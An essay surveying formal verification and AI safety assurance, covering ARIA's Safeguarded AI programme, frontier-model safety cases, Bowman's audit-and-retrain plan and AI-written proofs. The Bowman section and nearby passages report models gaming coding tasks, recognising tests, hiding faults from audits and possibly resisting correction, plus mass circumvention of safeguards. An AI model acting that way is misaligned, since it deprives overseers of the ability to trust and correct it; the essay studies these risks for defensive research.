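Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof is probably unsafe, because powerful AI will find and exploit any weakness. He thinks critics have misunderstood this as a claim that proof makes safety easy. He compares them with De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, whose 1979 paper he blames for setting computer science back by decades. If he is right about powerful AI, proofs are badly needed, but they may not be possible.

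Dalrymple and colleagues argue that accurate world models are possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require a good understanding of how the world works. They conclude that if AI can become that dangerous, accurate world models must be possible too. However, a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong, whereas an attacker needs only one plan that works. An AI's understanding of the world might also be in a form that people cannot read or check.

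### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British research agency ARIA has put substantial public money into these ideas. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan for a programme he directed. The programme aimed to show that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) could help people build gatekeepers for other AI systems. One part would develop tools for writing world models and checking proofs. A machine-learning part would adapt frontier models to help write the world models, find the proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. A third would try out the results in industry.

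The goal was general, but Dalrymple promised a first demonstration in "at least one narrow domain", such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. He wanted problems that scientists already understood in principle and for which some controller already existed, so that the new controller could be compared with the old one. The problems also had to come in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to beyond current methods. Someone looking for a tractable problem could use much the same criteria. After early feedback, ARIA also brought forward its first work with potential users so that their needs could shape the tools.

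The demonstration's ambitious aim was to help persuade governments and companies to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees. Dalrymple estimated that they expected this to require 30 years of research and to yield only 3 percent of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. In his simplified model, those expectations gave them no reason to cooperate, but cooperation could become rational if a successful programme convinced them that it would take 13 years and yield 6 percent.

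ARIA's funding rules also favour ambitious work. A programme must aim for something that would change people's idea of what is possible and that is unlikely to happen without ARIA, so routine verification that a railway or chip maker would pay for anyway does not qualify. This gives researchers an incentive to avoid some tractable problems, but the rule is sensible because public money does more good where companies will not pay.

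ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained why the agency had dropped the machine-learning part. Applications for its main phase were about to close when Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably not select any team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway.

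Ammann had become the programme's director by May 2026, when ARIA published its new plan. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million set aside for machine learning had gone to the tools instead because of faster progress in AI, the same reason Dalrymple gave. She added that the programme would now concentrate on making society more resilient, because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time.

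ARIA stopped the machine-learning work before choosing a team for the main phase, so the programme's history doesn't show whether that part of the plan would have succeeded. ARIA did not say that guarantees for general-purpose AI had proved impossible.

The tools became more ambitious after the change. The 2024 plan concentrated on AI that controls physical systems, but the new tools are also meant for software, computer hardware, groups of AI agents and scientific models. Ammann compares the most ambitious version with the relational model of 1970, the mathematical idea behind SQL databases. The tools would let many AI agents write formal models and proofs while people check the specifications and assumptions.

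The first applications, however, became easier. The programme now starts with cybersecurity, where Ammann cites the HACMS vehicles as evidence that verified software can resist attack. In the November interview, ARIA said Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of a power grid, a water system or an air traffic control network. A firewall handles messages in formats that engineers have defined, whereas a controller for the grid itself would need a world model covering the weather and people's demand for electricity. The change moves the programme down Dodds's ladder, from physical equipment towards ordinary software.

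Dalrymple started there because AI was changing society sooner than he had expected, and because people working on information technology learn more quickly whether something works. Supporters of starting with narrow systems also value quick feedback, so ARIA's change of direction gives their view some support, but it doesn't show that the agency should have ignored the hard case from the start. The effort to model many kinds of system may produce tools that are useful well beyond firewalls, or it may delay tools for firewall engineers. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

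### Safety cases for frontier models

Companies are already releasing frontier models without proofs of safety, and several now include safety cases in their policies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer would have to state where and how people will use the model, what level of risk is acceptable, why the model meets that level, and what evidence supports the argument. Reviewers should assume the model is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

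In one example safety case, the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in 10 million a year. Confirming this by observation would take about 30 million years, so the developer argues indirectly that the model is not capable enough to cause such a disaster. The evidence includes capability tests and reports from outside testers, with an allowance for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. If the model improves by more than that, the developer must write a new case.

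It is hard to get from that evidence to one in 10 million. Even if a model failed every test of whether it can help make a weapon, the results would not show how likely it is that the tests missed something. Buhl and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration, and they say that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous models.

It is also becoming harder to argue that an AI system is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. The latest Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that AI has surpassed experts with PhDs on some tests of skills relevant to biological and chemical weapons. Models can also often tell when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. A developer whose model has dangerous abilities has to argue instead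 that its safeguards will hold, but participants in one competition found more than 60,000 ways to get past the safeguards of 19 AI systems.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who are specialists in older industries, criticise alignment researchers for borrowing the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation but leaving out much of what makes it useful. Engineers in those industries start the case when they begin developing a system and update it until the system is retired. They look for hazards early enough to change the design. Researchers working on frontier AI usually write the case for a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests have not found anything bad enough to prevent release. Aircraft makers also run tests, such as checking what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but they rely as well on design decisions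 they made long before the test.

When a developer starts thinking about the safety case affects which safety measures it can still use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards before training a model. Compared with models given safeguards after training, this model was more than 10 times as resistant to later attempts to teach it the missing material. A developer who starts thinking about the safety case before training can plan to filter the data and record how well the filter works, but one who starts just before release would have to train the model again.

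Feakins and colleagues have a good point, but some of the disagreement is about emphasis. Buhl and colleagues mention that engineers in some industries begin a safety case before building the system, and the decision to release a model is just their main example. Traditional methods may also be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which people use for almost anything. An engineer can list the hazards of a railway signal because it does one job in a known place. Even in older industries, Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

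The Singapore Consensus concludes that current methods for giving numerical guarantees are neither common nor practical for frontier AI, and cannot support strong assurances about how such models will behave. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who helped to lead the Consensus, also co-wrote the paper that proposed guaranteed safe AI. The Consensus still supports further research on such guarantees. The uses of formal verification it lists include proving properties of the code that AI writes, of the software that connects a model to other systems, and of the measures that contain the model.

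## When it pays to start with narrow systems

Researchers who want assurance for general-purpose AI can work on it directly, or they can first spend some years on narrow systems and apply what they learn. The better choice depends on how much time they have, how much of the narrow work transfers, and whether general-purpose systems raise problems that narrow ones lack.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers working directly on the hard case have a 5 percent chance of solving it each year. Researchers who first spend four years on narrow systems cannot solve it in that time, but afterwards their chance is 20 percent a year. Over n years, where n is at least 4, direct work succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95^n, and starting with narrow systems succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^(n − 4). If nothing learned from narrow systems helps with the hard case, the chance after the four years is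 still 5 percent a year.

| Years available | Direct work | Narrow systems first | Narrow systems first, no transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 percent | 20 percent | 5 percent |
| 6 | 26 percent | 36 percent | 10 percent |
| 10 | 40 percent | 74 percent | 26 percent |

One extra year reverses the ranking. If nothing from the work on narrow systems transfers, starting with them is the worse choice no matter how long the researchers have, because the four years spent on them are wasted.

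Starting with narrow systems can be worth the delay even if the work transfers only modestly. With ten years available, the narrow work has to raise the yearly chance of success from 5 percent to a little over 8 percent. With six years, it has to raise that chance to about 14 percent.

Nobody knows the deadline, but starting with narrow systems can be worthwhile even if time may be short. Suppose the deadline is either four or ten years away. With four years, starting with narrow systems achieves nothing, while direct work has a 19 percent chance of succeeding. Starting with narrow systems is still better unless the chance of the four-year deadline is above about 64 percent.

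Hard systems may also raise a problem that narrow ones don't. If solving it takes three years under either plan, both plans are delayed by three years, and starting with narrow systems pulls ahead at nine years instead of six.

The example treats the field as a single team that has to choose between two kinds of work. A real field can do both at once, so these conditions affect how many people should do each.

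### Too slow, or only one try

In an online discussion, one alignment researcher predicted that the field as it stood in 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by working on whatever was tractable, even if every computer disappeared. But the researcher expected this to take far too long, because aligning superhuman AI requires understanding aspects of minds that nobody has thought of yet, and people may build such AI before then. Wentworth is more critical of such work.

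The worry about time has some support in the history of verification, where Infer took about ten years to become heavily used. If the narrow phase in the example took ten years instead of four, it would be worth starting only if at least about thirteen years were available.

Other researchers argue that people will get only one critical try at alignment, because an AI system might become capable enough to stop anyone from correcting it if the alignment method failed. A collision-avoidance network can make errors, but it can't conceal them or prevent researchers from fixing them. These researchers think most alignment research avoids the difficulty of having only one try by making optimistic assumptions about it.

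The opposing argument is that people almost never solve a remote, complex problem on the first attempt, so they have to break it into parts they can test. One writer who started from the "one try" view came to think both arguments were extremely important, and wanted researchers to build tests as close to the final problem as possible, practise on them, and keep making them closer. Practice audits of models with deliberately hidden faults are a step in this direction.

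Both arguments can be right, because researchers who get only one try at the real problem can still rehearse many times. Rehearsals help only if their results carry over to the real problem, and a model that people have trained to hide a fault may hide it differently from one that learned to do so on its own. These rehearsals also use large language models, so the system is still hard to study even though the question is easier. The case for testable parts is therefore not automatically a case for narrow systems.

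### Bowman's case for trial and error

In *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman argues that developers will probably not understand alignment deeply in time, but can probably manage without that understanding for the first AI systems with the abilities of human experts. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters.

A developer following Bowman's plan trains a model with existing methods and audits it at several points, using many different techniques. If an audit finds signs that the model is misaligned, the developer looks for the likely cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training, changes something and tries again. The developer keeps monitoring the model after release. Bowman gives a limited early example from Claude 3.7. Tests of partly trained versions found the model gaming its coding tasks, and Anthropic partly fixed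 this by adjusting the training.

The plan depends most on the premise that some known technique would reveal a dangerously misaligned model before it did irreversible harm. Bowman also assumes that existing training methods can produce a well-aligned model but sometimes fail, and that theorists won't soon be able to predict which attempts will succeed.

Bowman acknowledges that repetition weakens the tests. A developer who keeps changing the training until a model passes the audits may end up with one that is good at passing audits but still misaligned. Suppose 95 percent of training attempts produce a misaligned model, and each test misses 30 percent of misaligned models but never rejects an aligned one. If the tests fail independently, 63 percent of the models that pass two tests are misaligned, but only about 1 percent of those that pass six. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned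 model, the figure for two tests falls to 8 percent. The danger therefore depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. Bowman thinks a developer with excellent versions of all his proposed tests might repeat the process thousands of times safely, while one with two or three tests could fail after a handful of attempts.

That calculation depends on the six tests being independent, and they may not be. A model that can tell when people are testing it might pass all six for the same reason. Bowman wants researchers to check for this by building misaligned models that try to get past every test. He accepts that if these models fail, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in so many ways.

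Bowman expects the plan to stop working for AI that reasons much better than people, but he hopes that by then AI systems at the level of human experts will be doing much of the safety research. He also admits that his approach largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety. This is a serious loss for assurance, because a developer could show that it had found and fixed many problems but could not use that record to establish a limit such as one disaster in 10 million years.

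If Bowman is right, developers of the first human-level systems need good audits of large models more urgently than proofs about small ones. Work on narrow systems could still be useful later, when his method no longer works.

### AI that writes proofs

AI could also make the narrow work much faster. If it cut the four years in the example to one, starting with narrow systems would have a 59 percent chance of success within five years, compared with 23 percent for direct work. If AI doubled the speed of both kinds of research, five years would produce as much research as ten do now, and the chances would be 74 percent for starting with narrow systems and 40 percent for direct work. But if faster AI progress also halved the time available, the chances would be the same as without the speedup.

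AI has greatly sped up software verification. The talk *Provably Safe AI* reported in 2025 that AI could prove 96 percent of a set of existing programs correct, up from 68 percent a year earlier. When people supplied only the specification and AI had to write both the program and the proof, it succeeded 82 percent of the time in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of each proof automatically, compared with 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean.

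In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a harder task. They deleted experts' proofs written in Iris, a framework for proving facts about programs that run several tasks at once in shared memory, and had the AI write new ones. A single lemma, or intermediate result, can take an expert hours or days to prove. A program checked each attempt and returned any error, and the AI could retry up to 30 times.

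*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write and verify whole software repositories made up of many connected parts. *RAIN* (2026) and *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) describe agents designed specifically to write proofs.

| Work | Task | Success | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kan and colleagues | lemmas in the core of Iris | all 4,257 | 321 seconds each on average, about 380 hours in total |
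| Kan and colleagues | lemmas about Rust's standard libraries | all 217 | 706 seconds each on average |
| Ye and colleagues | write and fully verify a repository | 27 of 43 | up to 90 minutes each |
| *RAIN* | theorems about software | over 90 percent on several benchmarks | well below general coding agents on the same theorems |
| *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* | statements to prove about programs | 89.2 percent | 17 cents per problem on a separate mathematics benchmark |

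Earlier AI systems had proved about 12 to 48 percent of the theorems in their benchmarks, which were mostly easier than Iris. Claude proved 79 percent of the core Iris lemmas on its first attempt. Kan and colleagues paid by subscription rather than per use, so they give no price per proof.

The original Iris proofs are public, so the model could have seen them in training. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* warns that such data makes it hard to separate reasoning from recall. Kan and colleagues report that, apart from trivial one-line cases, the AI's proofs differed from the experts'. The AI also proved all 72 lemmas from three parts of Iris that nobody had yet translated into Lean, although similar proofs existed in Rocq, another proof language.

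Ye and colleagues' results show that larger systems are harder for agents to verify. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 percent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. Ten repositories defeated every agent. In Iris, experts had already worked out which lemmas were needed and in what order, whereas Ye and colleagues' agents had to invent their own. Ye and colleagues also used the best agent's proofs to measure how long a chain of lemmas each specification needed. Other runs proved about 84 percent of the specifications that needed no extra lemmas, but only about 51 percent of those that needed a chain of four or more.

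The seL4 team had the same difficulty with its kernel. So large systems do raise problems that small ones don't, at least in software. But they look more like a matter of degree than a barrier. Some of the weaker agents were still writing proofs when their time ran out, and newer models will probably finish more repositories.

### What cheap proofs leave undone

Mike Dodds of Galois predicted that once proofs were easy to produce, engineers would be held up by specifications. Kleppmann also expects specifications to become the difficult part, but he thinks writing one is far easier than writing a proof by hand. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* distinguishes software that doesn't do what its specification requires from software whose specification doesn't require the right thing. Making proofs easier to produce addresses the first kind of failure.

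Examples of the second are already appearing in software that AI has written and verified. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that a transposition error in how a security program derived its keys passed every proof. Ordinary tests, attempts to communicate with other programs, and people reading the specifications revealed the errors that the proofs missed. In a few of Ye and colleagues' repositories, agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to verify. This was within the rules because the specifications didn't mention speed.

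In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write every line of code and proof for a set of programs that check the answers of other verification tools. People reviewed only the specifications. The checkers exposed faults in five solvers that were either widely used or built for research, some of which had declared solvable problems unsolvable. But an early version's proof did not cover the step that reports the result. When Philipp swapped the commands that report success and failure as a test, the altered checker still passed verification, and it printed "verified" every time it rejected an answer. The proof now covers that step. Philipp notes that his safeguards can stop an agent from changing a specification but cannot ensure that the specification was right.

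### Can AI write the specifications too?

Test scores don't clearly show how well AI writes specifications. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing specifications for 164 small programming problems. The best, a Google model from late 2025, succeeded on 28 percent. But a specification counted as a success only if it came with AI-written proofs that it accepted a long list of correct examples. The best AI prover could write such proofs for only 30 percent of the specifications written by human experts. The low score may therefore reflect AI's ability to write proofs at the time more than the quality of its specifications.

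*Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI writes better specifications if it first asks the user questions about what they want. In the best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked the questions and GPT-5.6 wrote the specification. This produced correct specifications for 65.6 percent of 189 tasks, 12 tasks more than GPT-5.6 managed without the questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs, asking questions made the results slightly worse. The "user" was another AI that could see the correct answer, so it was much more help than Dodds's clients would have been.

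It is also hard to tell whether a specification is good. Many specifications have two parts. The first says which inputs the program must handle, and the second says what must be true of its output. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a specification that passed every test of the second part but accepted none of the inputs the program was supposed to handle. If no input qualifies, any program meets the specification, including one that does nothing useful. The researchers built this example on purpose, so it doesn't show how often AI makes the mistake.

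Another danger is that AI will treat the existing code as a guide to what the code should do. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a written requirement and a program that might not meet it. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. The models sometimes wrote specifications that copied the bug or were too weak to expose it, so the faulty program passed verification. More careful prompting did not fully solve this. An AI method that reasoned in ordinary language, without formal proof, was better at judging which programs met their requirements.

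The best evidence against Dodds's prediction comes from *Specula*, whose AI agents wrote formal models and rules for 48 real systems, including the database MongoDB. The agents found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. Developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them. Each run took 1.4 to 9.9 hours, whereas some of the same researchers had previously needed months to write good specifications of comparable systems.

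*Specula* requires the agents to support each rule with evidence from the code, the documents or the project's history. A textbook rule for systems like MongoDB is that they must save data to disk before reporting it as committed. The agents found that MongoDB's developers had deliberately relaxed this rule to make the database faster, so the agents wrote a weaker one. They could work out what the developers wanted because there was a record of it. That would not work for PDF, because its users never agreed on what they wanted.

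When no record exists, someone has to ask the user what they want. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could be 1, 3, 4 if the user wants to drop every number that appears twice. One tool finds inputs for which possible programs give different results and asks the user which result is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent. Automated checks can also catch what people miss. Expert reviewers had given a strong rating to a specification for finding the elements two lists share, even though a program that always returned an empty list would have met it.

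Dodds therefore seems right that deciding what a system should do is hard, since people still have to settle disagreements and choose between reasonable interpretations. But Dodds seems too pessimistic about the work of writing those decisions down. AI can already write many useful partial specifications, and these are often enough to find serious bugs.

Specifications may not be the only obstacle. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* argues that the field's main remaining problem is that proofs made with different tools don't fit together. For example, the C language has dozens of incompatible formal definitions, so engineers can't easily combine a proof about a program with one about the operating system it runs on. By Dodds's distinction, this problem looks expensive rather than difficult to solve, and AI should make solving it cheaper.

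Proofs that take little effort to produce will help most with the ordinary software around an AI system, such as payment guards, parsers and firewalls. Ammann (2026) explains that ARIA moved its programme in this direction after AI became able to write far more software than people can check. Verification work that used to take engineers years may soon take days, so researchers would sacrifice less in choosing between narrow and hard problems than they do in the example.

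In *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?*, Dodds (2026) suggests that the most important software to verify may be AI systems themselves. Making proofs easier to produce helps much less there, because it doesn't provide the missing specifications or explain how trained networks work. Progress in writing proofs about software speeds up work on narrow programs, but researchers still have to find out how much of that progress transfers to neural networks.
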